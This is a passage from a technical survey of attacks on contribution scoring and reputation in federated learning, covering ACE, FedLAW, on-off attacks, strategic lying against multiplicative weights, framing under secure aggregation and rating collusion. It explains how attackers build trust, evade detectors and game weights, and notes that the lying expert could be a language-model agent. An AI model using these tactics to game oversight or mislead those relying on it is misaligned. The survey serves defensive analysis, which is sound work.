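Neither scheme needs validation data. Both score a client by the cosine similarity between its update and the aggregate, on the theory that a client whose update resembles the aggregate contributed more to it. GDR uses this similarity to estimate a Shapley value. But an average of many updates resembles the aggregate better than any single update does, because averaging removes noise. For example, suppose ten clients' honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another. If one client instead sends the average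 of ten honest updates from the previous round, scaled to normal length, it scores 0.66 and the others score 0.44, assuming the honest direction hasn't changed. That gives it 14% of the total score. If scores set the weights, the aggregate then moves towards that client's update, which raises its score further, until its share settles at about 16%.

### ACE: predicting the next update

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *ACE*. The malicious client predicts the global update that the server is about to compute and submits the prediction as its own work. It knows which scoring method the server uses but sees neither the other clients' updates nor its own score. The attack goes like this:

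1. The client stores the last few global models, three by default. The differences between them are the past global updates.
2. In the first rounds it has too little history, so it resubmits the previous global update with a little noise, or trains normally.
3. After that, it predicts the next update as $\hat g^t = g^{t-1} + H^t(w^t - w^{t-1})$. Here $g^{t-1}$ is the last global update and $H^t$ describes how updates change as the model moves. The client estimates the product from its stored history with a standard method, L-BFGS, and never builds the full matrix.
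4. If the correction $H^t(w^t - w^{t-1})$ is longer than the model's last step, the client distrusts the prediction and falls back on the methods in step 2.
5. Otherwise it submits the prediction. Against cosine scores it can also multiply the prediction by a number $c > 1$, and against validation scores it can predict two rounds ahead.

A client can predict the model's next step using only the server's broadcasts. Suppose the model has one parameter, which moved from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4. The steps were 2 and 1.6, so the step shrank by 0.4 while the parameter moved by 2, or 0.2 per unit. The parameter has since moved another 1.6, so the next step should shrink by 0.32, to 1.28. This prediction is exact if the loss is a parabola.

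The saving is large. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack took 0.004 seconds per round and honest training took 1.10.

### How much ACE gained

Xu and colleagues tested five scoring methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). FedSV computes Shapley values from validation loss, LOO applies leave-one-out to the same loss, and CFFL measures each client's accuracy on validation data. GDR and RFFL use cosine similarity. The tests normally had ten clients, and the attacker was the client that would have scored lowest without the attack. The table gives the attacker's percentage of the total score on CIFAR-10, without and with the attack, and its final rank.

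| Method | Equal data | Uneven amounts | Uneven classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedSV | 9.2 → 15.1 (1st) | −2.4 → 13.7 (2nd) | −39.2 → 11.9 (5th) |
| LOO | 5.1 → 23.1 (1st) | −13.6 → 17.4 (2nd) | – |
| CFFL | 9.9 → 10.5 (1st) | 8.6 → 10.6 (2nd) | 7.9 → 11.5 (2nd) |
| RFFL | 9.6 → 19.2 (1st) | 4.5 → 19.6 (1st) | 9.6 → 18.9 (1st) |

(A score is negative when the client makes the model worse. For LOO with uneven classes, the paper repeats FedSV's figures, probably by mistake.)

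Ranks can overstate the attack's effect. Under CFFL with equal data, all ten clients are nearly tied, so the attacker climbs from last to first even though its share rises only from 9.9% to 10.5%. This would barely change payments made in proportion to the score, but a bonus for the top client would go to the attacker.

RFFL is the more worrying case because its scores also set the weights. In the ten-client tests, the attacker gets nearly twice an equal share. With 50 clients and uneven amounts of data, its share rose from 0.7% to 6.4%, more than three times an equal share. Multiplying the prediction by 2.5 added little in the ten-client tests, for example raising the attacker's share from 19.6% to 21.2%. A server that rescales all updates to the same length would remove that extra gain but not the larger gain from the prediction itself.

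Xu and colleagues compared ACE with a simpler attack that resubmits the last global update without predicting anything. On Tiny-ImageNet with uneven classes, the attacking client ranked last under CFFL with the simpler attack and second with ACE. ACE's success can also depend on the check in step 4. Without it, the attacker stayed last under CFFL when clients held uneven amounts of CIFAR-10 data, and the model's accuracy was 56.9% instead of 62.0%.

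### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the attack

The attack hardly reduced the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues state that accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, though their table shows slightly larger gaps, up to 1.4 percentage points below the run without an attack. In 27 of the 45 combinations of method, dataset and data split, the final model was more accurate with the attack. On MNIST with uneven classes, CFFL's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.2%. The attacker had poor data, and under the attack its update was a forecast based on everyone's data.

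A defence that monitors only accuracy would therefore detect no problem, and might even record an improvement. The other clients are paid less. If those with good data leave as a result, the model will eventually get worse, but no test in the experiments would have shown this. Where the score sets the weight, the attacker also has influence that it hasn't used. Xu and colleagues didn't test what happens if it then starts sending harmful updates. By the formula for weight share, a client with 19.6% of the weight moves the average about twice as far as one with 10%.

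They tried six countermeasures on CIFAR-10, giving the server the correct number of attackers:

- Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FABA and Sniper look for updates far from the others.
- FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are too similar to each other over time.
- Random guessing picks a client by chance.

Random guessing did best, finding the attacker in 10% of rounds. The other five caught it in at most two of 60 rounds, and often in none. The first four fail because the attacker's update is close to the average, and they remove such updates last. FoolsGold fails because it needs two clients that resemble each other, and here there was only one attacker.

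A result that far below chance is informative because a server could instead flag the update closest to the aggregate, though it would then also flag honest clients with typical data. A better test may be for the server to use the same past models as the attacker to make the same prediction, then check whether anyone submits it. An attacker could add noise to hide the match, but the noise would lower its score. Xu and colleagues tested neither idea.

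### Scores that depend on the aggregation rule

A client's contribution score can also depend on the aggregation rule. Pejo and colleagues point out that researchers almost always test these scores with plain federated averaging, whereas a real system may need a rule that copes with attackers or uneven data. They compared scores under four alternatives: Krum, Zeno, FedProx (which keeps clients' models close to the global one during training) and FedNova (which corrects for clients doing different amounts of training). These rules substantially distorted the scores, even when every client was honest.

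Krum uses only one client's update. If the server removes a client that Krum didn't pick, the result usually stays the same, so that client's leave-one-out score is zero. The client that Krum did pick can get all the credit, even if its update was only slightly more central than the next one. An operator who adopts Krum for security may therefore unintentionally stop paying most of its honest clients.

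Pejo and colleagues also built two attacks for a client that cares about its own score and perhaps its competitors' scores. In Self Improvement, the client crafts its update to raise its own score, and in Targeted Decrease, to lower a chosen rival's. They report that both attacks worked across a range of datasets, models and scoring methods. Targeted Decrease does go beyond ACE, but they are wrong to describe ACE as tested only on a cosine-based score, since three of ACE's five targets use validation data.

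In the three-client example, B's presence cut A's leave-one-out score from 10 to 2 only because B's update did the same job. A competitor that can imitate A's update could lower A's score this way on purpose. The model would still improve by 2 points, and A's data would be as good as before.

### Learning the weights together with the model

The schemes so far compute a score and then turn it into a weight. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, instead treats the weights as part of what the system learns. Its method, FedLAW, looks for the model $\theta$ and the weights $w_i$ that solve

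$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i f_i(\theta) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad 0\le w_i\le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights above zero}$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data. The cap $t$ is necessary because the sum would otherwise be smallest with all the weight on whichever client has the lowest loss.

Each round has two exchanges. The clients first send gradients, and the server takes a trial step with the old weights. The clients then evaluate the trial model and return their losses and new gradients. The server raises a client's score if its first gradient agrees with the weighted sum of the new ones, and lowers the score if its loss is high. It keeps the $s$ highest scores, adjusts those weights to respect the cap, and repeats the step from the original model. The goal is to find a group of clients whose joint update works well for that group.

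The cap limits each client's weight but only loosely limits the combined weight of a group. To exclude exactly $b$ attackers among $n$ clients, the paper sets $s = n-b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$. With 200 clients and 80 attackers, the server keeps 120 clients at 1/120 each. If the ranking failed completely and kept all the attackers, they would hold 80/120, or 67%, of the weight, compared with 40% if all 200 clients had equal weight. The paper also proves that these settings give every remaining client the same weight, so the server learns only which clients to keep. A looser cap lets the weights vary but also lets a group of attackers hold even more of the total.

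The main guarantee assumes that attackers are a minority and that their gradients are no longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping. It also assumes that honest clients' average losses differ little, by $\varepsilon$ on average. The error bound contains the term $\sqrt{2b\,\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where $b$ is the number of attackers and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.01 and there are 80 attackers, this term alone is about 12.6, and the bound on the update's direction applies only if the true gradient is longer than the whole error. The paper reports that measured values of $\varepsilon$ were very small even with very uneven data, which reduces the term, but a small learning rate increases it.

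The experiments, which used 200 clients and averaged five runs, are more encouraging than the bound. With 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best defence. With more uneven data and reversed gradients, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the next best. On MNIST, its lead under reversed gradients was 3.6%. It only matched the strongest alternatives against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*.

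### Who computes the losses

FedLAW's server has no validation data. Each client computes the loss on its own data and reports the result, so the server can't check it directly. If the server ranked clients by loss alone, a client could easily get the maximum weight by reporting a loss of zero.

FedLAW also uses the gradients, so a false loss has to make up for a bad gradient. Starting from equal weights, attacker $j$ outranks honest client $i$ if

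$$f_i - \hat f_j > \alpha\,\langle g_i - g_j,\, F\rangle$$

where $\hat f_j$ is the loss it reports, $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two clients' gradients, and $F$ is the weighted sum of the new gradients. Suppose the honest gradient's product with $F$ is 1 and the attacker's is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so if the honest loss is 0.5, the attacker must report less than 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.01, anything below 0.48 will do. The smaller the learning rate, the smaller the lie it takes.

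The paper proposes that the server discard suspiciously low losses, and argues that an attacker who sends a strongly misaligned gradient must understate its loss by enough to stand out. An understatement of 0.2 might well stand out, but one of 0.02 may be within the normal spread. In the test described earlier, understating the loss delayed the collapse of the attackers' weights but didn't prevent it. This is good evidence that the attack fails at the learning rate used, but it doesn't establish what would happen at a much smaller rate.

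An attacker could also combine a false loss with an update like ACE's. The attacker's gradient would agree with the aggregate, so the false loss would not have to offset poor alignment, and reporting a slightly low loss would help the attacker stay among the kept clients. The paper argues that an attacker who follows the honest direction can do little damage, because the cap limits its weight. That is true of damage to the model, but if the operator also paid clients by weight, this attacker would receive a full share without doing any work.

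If the server computed the losses itself on clean data, as Zeno does, clients could no longer misreport them. But the validation data would have to represent every client, or clients with unusual data would again get low scores.

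## Weights from past behaviour

A verdict based on one round is often wrong, so many schemes compute a client's reputation with the same kind of running average as GDR and RFFL:

$$r' = \gamma r + (1-\gamma)\,s$$

Here $r$ is the old reputation, $r'$ the new one and $s$ the latest verdict, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). At $\gamma = 0.9$ the latest verdict has a 10% weight in the new reputation, and its influence halves every six or seven rounds.

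Suppose a filter flags honest clients in 20% of rounds and attackers in 60%. A server that dropped every flagged update would lose 20% of the honest updates and keep 40% of the malicious ones. If each flag instead counts as a verdict of 0, reputations settle around 0.8 for honest clients and 0.4 for attackers. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the running average is about as precise as a plain average over 19 rounds, so reputations typically fluctuate by only about 0.1 and the two groups rarely overlap.

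This precision comes with a delay, because the server weights each update by the client's reputation from earlier rounds. A client's first attack therefore gets all the weight that the client gained by behaving well.

### Seven bad rounds, sixteen good ones

In an on-off attack, a participant behaves well to gain reputation, attacks until it falls, then behaves well again. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the server detects every attack, an attacker whose reputation starts at 1.0 falls to $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ after attacking for seven rounds in a row. After $n$ good rounds, its reputation is $1 - 0.52 \times 0.9^n$, which passes 0.9 at $n = 16$. The attacker has then spent 7 of 23 rounds attacking and can start again.

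A longer memory lengthens this cycle but doesn't change the share of rounds spent attacking. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the weight takes 14 bad rounds to fall to 0.49 and 32 good rounds to recover above 0.9, so the attacker still attacks in 30% of rounds.

Spacing attacks out works better than attacking in bursts, because each attack lowers the weight of the next. An attacker that strikes once every ten rounds has a reputation of 0.94 at every strike and never falls below 0.85, while one that strikes every second round has a reputation of about 0.53 at each strike.

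The running average limits the total damage. Averaged over all rounds, an attacker's malicious updates carry at most about 0.26 of the weight they would have if it could attack every round at full reputation. This is an improvement over equal weights, but it depends on the server detecting every attack, because an attack that the server judges to be good does not lower the attacker's reputation.

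Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, go further and claim that their scheme is robust against attackers who alternate between honest and malicious updates. The scheme is for operators of critical infrastructure who jointly train a model to detect network intrusions. It uses the running average with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the verdict is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the trimmed mean of all updates. In one test, 20% of clients began reversing their updates in round 10. Their reputations were below 0.3 by round 30, while those of honest clients stayed above 0.85. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates, and their reputations partly recovered. Rahmati and Rahmati attribute the scheme's robustness to the running average, which they say prevents a quick recovery when $\gamma = 0.9$.

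Their own numbers don't support this. Honest reputations in that test stay at roughly 0.85, so honest updates must receive verdicts of around that value. An attacker at 0.3 that takes part honestly ten times therefore rises to $0.85 - 0.55 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.66$, more than three quarters of an honest client's weight. The average moves a tenth of the way towards each new verdict, so reputation recovers at the same relative speed as it falls. Later in the paper, they concede that an attacker who knows the formula could keep its similarity high while doing subtle damage.

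### A malicious expert against multiplicative weights

Two papers from 2020 study how much an attacker can gain by timing its lies: *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, by Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, and *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, by Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang. Both use a model with only two participants, which could be two language-model agents that a program consults about yes-or-no questions.

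1. In each round, two experts predict an outcome that is either 0 or 1. The honest expert is right with probability $\mu$, independently of everything else. The malicious expert knows the outcome and chooses whether to lie.
2. The forecaster averages the two predictions using the experts' weights, which add up to 1. Its loss is the distance between this average and the true outcome.
3. The forecaster then multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a penalty factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. A smaller $\epsilon$ is a harsher penalty.

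This update rule is called multiplicative weights. If the malicious expert has weight $p$, there are four possibilities:

| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss | Malicious expert's next weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies | Right | $p$ | Falls to $g(p)$ |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | $p$ |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | $p$ |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | $1-p$ | Rises to $g^{-1}(p)$ |

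The function for a fall in weight is

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac1p-1\right)\frac1\epsilon}$$

and $g^{-1}$ reverses it exactly. When both experts are wrong, they get the same penalty and their relative weights don't change.

An expert that always lies soon loses almost all its weight. The forecaster then follows the honest expert and has a long-run loss of $1-\mu$ per round, the same as without the liar. Etesami and colleagues proved that, over a long period, an attacker who must fix its whole plan in advance can't do noticeably better than by always lying. They also showed that the best plan for an attacker who reacts to events can be complicated, but can be computed in time proportional to $N^3$ for $N$ rounds.

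Bayraktar and colleagues found a simple reactive strategy that does better than always lying. The attacker picks a weight $\rho$, lies whenever it has that weight, and tells the truth whenever it has the lower weight $g(\rho)$. At $\rho$, its weight falls to $g(\rho)$ if the honest expert is right, which happens with probability $\mu$. At $g(\rho)$, its weight returns to $\rho$ as soon as the honest expert makes a mistake, which happens with probability $1-\mu$ in each round. In the long run, the attacker spends a fraction $1-\mu$ of the rounds at $\rho$ and $\mu$ at $g(\rho)$.

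Compared with a loss of $1-\mu$, a lie at weight $\rho$ adds $\mu\rho$ on average, and a truth at weight $g(\rho)$ takes away $(1-\mu)g(\rho)$. Multiplying each by how often it happens gives the long-run loss:

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\big(\rho-g(\rho)\big)$$

So the attacker lies when a lie will have a large effect, and tells the truth to repair its record when the truth helps the forecaster only a little.

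With $\mu = 0.8$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and equal starting weights, $\rho = 0.5$ and $g(\rho) = 1/3$. The average loss is $0.2 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.6$ in the fifth of rounds when the attacker lies, and $0.2\times 2/3 \approx 0.13$ in the rest, when it tells the truth. The overall average loss is 0.227 instead of 0.20.

A designer might respond with a harsher penalty, but that makes things worse:

| Penalty factor $\epsilon$ | Weight when lying, $\rho$ | Weight when truthful, $g(\rho)$ | Long-run loss |
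| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.227 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.278 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.331 |

The harsh penalty also applies to the honest expert, which is wrong in a fifth of rounds. One mistake by the honest expert at the right moment restores all the weight the attacker lost by lying. The attacker's weight therefore swings between high and very low, and the attacker benefits from this swing.

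The last row assumes that the attacker starts with a weight of 0.9, perhaps because it earned a good reputation elsewhere. If it started from equal weights with a penalty factor of 0.01, it could never have a weight of exactly 0.9, because a single step up would take it to 0.99. The long-run loss from an equal start is 0.278, still clearly more than under the mild penalty.

Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no strategy can raise the long-run loss above $1-\mu^2$, or 0.36 here. Their simple strategy comes close to this limit when the penalty is very harsh and $\rho$ is well chosen, because $\rho - g(\rho)$ is then nearly 1. Multiplicative weights are still far better than always giving both experts half the weight, which would let an expert that always lied cause a loss of 0.60.

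### A learning rate that shrinks

The repair is to make each mistake matter less as the record grows. In round $t$, the forecaster gives each expert a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta_t M}$, where $M$ is the expert's total number of past mistakes and the learning rate is

$$\eta_t = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln 2}{t}}$$

With this rate, one extra mistake multiplies an expert's weight (before rescaling) by about 0.09 in round 1, 0.79 in round 100 and 0.98 in round 10,000. The swing between the high and low weights shrinks towards zero, and so does the attacker's profit. A standard theorem limits the forecaster's total loss over $N$ rounds to that of the better expert plus

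$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{8}}$$

The extra loss is at most 118 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. Over 100 rounds it is at most 12, or 0.12 per round, so the guarantee is weak for a training run of ordinary length.

Bayraktar and colleagues cite this theorem to prove that the long-run loss returns to $1-\mu$, but their paper uses a different update rule, for which the bound doesn't hold. Their rule multiplies the previous weight by $e^{-\eta_t}$ after each mistake, so early mistakes permanently keep the heavier penalty that applied when they were made. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth for 10,000 rounds and then lies in every round. With $\mu = 0.8$, it keeps more than half the weight for about 5,600 lies, and the average loss up to that point is about 0.36, the worst case that the repair was supposed to prevent. If the forecaster instead recalculates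 the weights from the total number of mistakes, the attacker loses its majority after about 2,500 lies, and the average loss is 0.20, which equals $1-\mu$.

Still, 2,500 lies in a row is a lot. The guarantee covers only average loss, so 10,000 nearly perfect rounds can offset a long run of bad ones. It also counts every round the same, with a maximum loss of 1. After 100 truthful rounds, the malicious expert has about 99% of the weight, because the honest one has made about 20 mistakes. If the malicious expert then lies once, the forecast is almost completely wrong, but this adds only 0.01 to the average. If that forecast decides whether to shut down a power station, average loss is the wrong measure. The same problem arises with the backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a single round.

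### Three recent schemes and the attacks they faced

Recent reputation schemes for federated learning are more elaborate than a plain running average. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) presents HRA, a scheme for networks of edge devices. The table compares HRA with FLARE and OpenCLAW-Nexus, which both multiply reputation by declared data size.

| Scheme | How a verdict changes reputation | Attacks tested |
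| --- | --- | --- |
| HRA | Running average of a score based on distance from the geometric median | Flipped labels, reversed updates, noise, backdoors, large perturbations |
| FLARE | Small step up after good behaviour, larger step down after suspicious behaviour | Flipped labels, scaled updates, small hidden shifts, imitation of honest statistics, alternating behaviour |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | Share of good outcomes, with older outcomes discounted by 5% per round | Reversed updates, backdoors, small hidden shifts, fake identities |

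HRA gives each update a score $\phi$, which is 1 if the update is close to the geometric median, 0 if it is far away, and in between otherwise. It weights the client by $r\phi$, the product of its reputation and the current score. A blatant attack therefore gets no weight even if the client has a perfect record. Sheikhi and colleagues tested what each factor contributes with ten clients, seven of them malicious:

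| Weight based on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Reputation and current score | 98.66% |
| Current score only | 84.77% |
| Reputation only | 78.52% |

Reputation did worst on its own, which the paper attributes to the damage attackers do before their reputations fall. It still added almost 14 percentage points to the current score, so keeping a record of past behaviour helped against these attackers.

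However, none of the attackers tried to exploit the reputation. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that an on-off attack is possible, but they don't report testing one. If an attacker whose updates each score 0.5 attacks in every round, its reputation also falls to 0.5 and its weight to 0.25. If it waits until its reputation is close to 1, the same update gets a weight of nearly 0.5. An attacker that stays close enough to the median to score 1 never loses any reputation. One remedy Sheikhi and colleagues suggest is to let old behaviour count for less over time, but a running average already does that, which lets an on-off attacker recover its reputation.

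The test with seven attackers out of ten also can't have included a simple form of collusion in which all seven send the same model. That model would have been the geometric median, since more than half of the points were there. The attackers would have received perfect scores, and honest clients beyond the upper distance limit would have lost all their weight and then their reputations. Accuracy was 98.66%, so the attackers must have done something less damaging. The result also depends on the limits that define "close" and "far". Raising them from 3 and 7 to 10 and 20, which lets more distant updates through, reduced accuracy to 55.35%. The statistical support is weaker than the paper claims, since six of its nine comparisons with other methods have p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05.

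FLARE, by Younesi and colleagues, adds a fixed amount to a client's reputation after good behaviour and subtracts a larger amount after suspicious behaviour. If the steps were 0.02 up and 0.10 down, a client would need five good rounds to recover from each detected attack, so an attacker could strike in at most one round in six without a lasting loss of reputation. This addresses the on-off attack directly, but an honest client occasionally judged suspicious also needs longer to recover. However, in the algorithm as printed, the server recalculates every selected client's reputation from three component scores at the start of each round, which would overwrite these adjustments before they could affect the client's weight.

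The first component measures how well a client's update agrees with its own earlier updates, the second how far it is from everyone else's, and the third how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are. FLARE changes the importance of each component depending on the attack it has detected. If it detects clients that alternate between good and bad behaviour, it doubles the factor for the third component. But an on-off attacker can easily take part in every round and respond promptly, which gives it a nearly perfect score on that component. An attacker can also score well on the first component by pushing in the same direction from the start, because its updates then agree with its earlier ones.

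FLARE also adjusts its reputation threshold, raising it as the model converges and lowering it as the share of suspicious updates rises. An attacker who controls several clients could exploit this by having some of them send obviously bad updates to lower the threshold for the others. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 when no clients look suspicious and falls by 0.05 for every 10% that do. If 30% of clients send obviously bad updates, the threshold falls to 0.45. The cut-off for excluding clients, which is half the threshold, then falls from 0.30 to 0.225, which lets a client with a reputation of 0.25 back into the average.

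Of these three schemes, FLARE comes closest to being tested against attacks on reputation, because some of the attackers in its evaluation alternate between good and bad behaviour. Younesi and colleagues report that it improved robustness by up to 16% over other defences when 5% to 30% of clients were malicious. However, alternating to avoid detection is not quite the same as tracking one's own reputation and attacking when it is highest, or lowering the threshold for others.

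OpenCLAW-Nexus counts outcomes. At least three other nodes test whether an update improves accuracy on a public set of validation images, and the majority decides whether the outcome is good ($o=1$) or bad ($o=0$). Each node has a count of good outcomes $\alpha$ and one of bad outcomes $\beta$, both of which start at 1:

$$\alpha' = 0.95\,\alpha + o,\qquad \beta' = 0.95\,\beta + (1-o),\qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

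The sum of the two counts approaches 20 as evidence accumulates, and from then on the formula is the same as a running average with $\gamma = 0.95$. The on-off cycle of 14 bad rounds and 32 good ones therefore also works against this formula. The formula reacts faster for newcomers, since one good outcome raises a new node's score from 0.5 to 0.67.

Jia and colleagues prove that the average gap between honest and malicious nodes' reputations approaches the gap between their rates of good outcomes. The proof assumes that these rates never change, an assumption that an on-off attacker violates. They acknowledge this and note that a formal analysis of attackers who first build up a reputation is still missing. In their tests, reputations separated after about 50 of 100 rounds, with honest nodes above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable nodes' low reputations are surprising, because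 these nodes failed only 40% of the time and should have settled near 0.6. Perhaps the evaluators also rejected many of these nodes' correct updates.

With 20% of nodes reversing their gradients, the scheme's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust and 71.4% for the best decentralised alternative. Jia and colleagues consider the 1.2-point lead modest and don't claim that it is statistically significant. The scheme had a clearer advantage against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, with 67.3% accuracy compared with Krum's 58.4%. This fits the case for memory, since those shifts look harmless in any one round but may receive slightly worse verdicts over many rounds.

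The penalty also doesn't apply in every round. The nodes vote after each round on whether to accept the new model, and the printed algorithm updates reputations only if they accept it. An attacker whose update spoils the model so badly that the other nodes reject it therefore wastes the round for everyone but keeps its reputation. It can do the same in the next round with the same weight.

### When reputation also decides who takes part

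A server can also use reputation to choose participants. This keeps bad clients out but creates a feedback loop. Clients with good reputations get more chances to take part, and only clients that take part can improve their reputations.

Rahmati and Rahmati give 70% of the places in each round to the clients with the highest reputations and fill the rest at random. Their tests had 50 clients and 20 places, so the top 14 clients were certain to take part and each of the other 36 had a one in six chance of getting one of the remaining six places. If a client's reputation fell to 0.48 and it needed 16 good rounds to get back above 0.9, recovery would take about 96 rounds on average, and training lasted only 100.

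This slows recovery much more than the running average does, so Rahmati and Rahmati are partly right that attackers can't recover quickly, though for a different reason. But the rule treats honest clients the same way. A hospital or power company whose data look unusual for a few rounds may fall out of the top group and stay out for the rest of training. The model then learns less from that client's data, so the client's next update is likely to look even more unusual.

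Attackers who get into the top group benefit from the same effect. Suppose ten of the 50 clients are malicious. They start by sending updates close to the average, such as the last global update with a little noise, which can have a higher cosine similarity than honest updates. If all ten reach the top group, they have half the places in every round, despite being a fifth of the clients. If reputations and data sizes are equal, they also have half the weight.

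If the attackers then all reverse their updates, the reputation system may not detect it. The verdict compares each update with a trimmed mean, which drops the four highest and four lowest of the 20 values for each parameter. If the honest updates roughly agree, six honest and six reversed values remain, and they cancel out. The reference is then mostly noise, so the verdicts are close to random for both groups. The attackers need patience and a good knowledge of the rule, but no more clients than the 20% that Rahmati and Rahmati used in their test.

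The strength of the feedback depends on how much reputation counts in selection. OpenCLAW-Nexus bases 30% of the selection score on reputation, 40% on hardware, 20% on current load and 10% on network delay. Jia and colleagues found that giving reputation a larger share made rounds less successful because it held newcomers back too much. With 100 places per round for 200 training nodes, the average node took part in 50 of 100 rounds and the busiest in 56, so the places were spread quite evenly.

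The weak feedback also makes a low reputation easier to offset. A node whose reputation drops from 0.85 to 0.40 loses $0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.135$ points in the selection score. A hardware score 0.34 higher makes up for this loss, so an attacker with better graphics processors could still be chosen after many bad rounds, although its low reputation would reduce its weight in the average.

### Punishing everyone in a bad round

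All these schemes assume that the server can judge each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. Rahmati and Rahmati use a version of secure aggregation in which clients mask their updates, and the masks cancel out only in the sum. Yet their reputation formula requires the cosine similarity of every individual update, and they don't explain how the server could compute it.

A server that sees only the sum can still tell whether a round went badly. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a bad round, which can work if attackers are careless. Suppose there are ten clients, one of them malicious, and the server draws five at random per round. The attacker attacks in every round it joins. If the server keeps a running average and gives each participant a verdict of 0 in a bad round and 1 in a good round, the attacker's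 reputation falls to zero and it loses all its weight. Honest clients are unfairly penalised too, with reputations averaging 0.56, because each shares 44% of its rounds with the attacker.

A more careful attacker can choose a victim. It strikes only when a particular honest client is in the same round and behaves well otherwise. Every bad round then includes both of them, and their records are equally bad. With two attackers who both follow this plan, the victim looks worse than either of them, because it is present whenever one of them strikes:

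| Client | Average reputation with one attacker | Average reputation with two attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Each attacker | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Other honest clients | 0.83 | 0.71 |

With two attackers, the victim has half the reputation of the clients that framed it. A server that removed the client with the worst record would remove an honest one. The attackers could then frame another honest client, and their share of the remaining clients would rise with each removal.

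The attack works only if the attackers know who else is taking part. If the server keeps the list of participants secret, the attackers can't time their attacks to the rounds a victim joins, and over many rounds their own records become worse than everyone else's. But a secret list is hard to combine with masks that pairs of clients agree on, as in Rahmati and Rahmati's design, because each client has to know whose masks to include for the sum to be correct.

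## Weights from other participants' ratings

Decentralised federated learning has no server to record participants' past behaviour. Each participant (a node) trains its own model, exchanges models with its neighbours and averages those it receives. A node has first-hand evidence only about its neighbours, and hardly any about one that has just joined, so it can learn more from other nodes' ratings. File-sharing networks and marketplaces for AI agents use ratings for the same reason.

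Ratings also come from untrusted participants, so attackers can poison them just as they can poison updates. Attackers can give honest participants false low ratings (badmouthing) and give one another false high ones (mutual promotion).

Suppose ten participants rate one another and four of them are attackers. Honest raters give honest participants 0.9 and attackers 0.2. Each participant's weight is the average of the nine ratings it receives.

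| What the attackers do | Honest participant's score | Attacker's score | Attackers' weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate truthfully | 0.90 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Promote one another | 0.90 | 0.47 | 26% |
| Badmouth honest participants | 0.50 | 0.20 | 21% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.47 | 38% |

Doing both gives the attackers almost the 40% they would have under equal weights, even though every honest rater judged them correctly. Using the median rating would bring them back to 13%, because most of each participant's raters are honest. But honest nodes can be a majority overall and still be outnumbered among the raters. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, the system of Jia and colleagues, as few as three nodes vote on each update. If the system drew three at random and a fifth of all nodes were malicious, attackers would outvote the honest raters about 10% of the time.

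### Weighing the raters

It seems sensible to give a rating more weight if the rater has a good reputation, but this makes the calculation circular because reputations are computed from ratings. The usual solution is to start with equal reputations, compute new ones from the weighted ratings, and repeat until they converge.

Weighting the raters increases the share of whichever side already has more weight. In the example with four attackers, it lowers their share from 38% to 33%. With five attackers out of ten participants, the first pass gives the attackers 58%, and further passes raise that until the honest participants have no weight left.

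It also assumes that participants who do good work rate others honestly, but an attacker can do good work so that its false ratings count.

### EigenTrust

In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a way to stop groups of colluders from benefiting from this circularity. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users (peers) offered fake or damaged files. The algorithm works like this:

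1. Peer $i$ counts its good downloads from peer $j$ and subtracts the bad ones, which gives $s_{ij}$.
2. It sets negative totals to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

3. Every peer passes its trust on to others in these proportions, again and again. On each pass, a fraction $a$ of all trust goes back to a few peers that the operator trusts from the start:

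$$t^{(k+1)}=(1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T}t^{(k)}+a\,p$$

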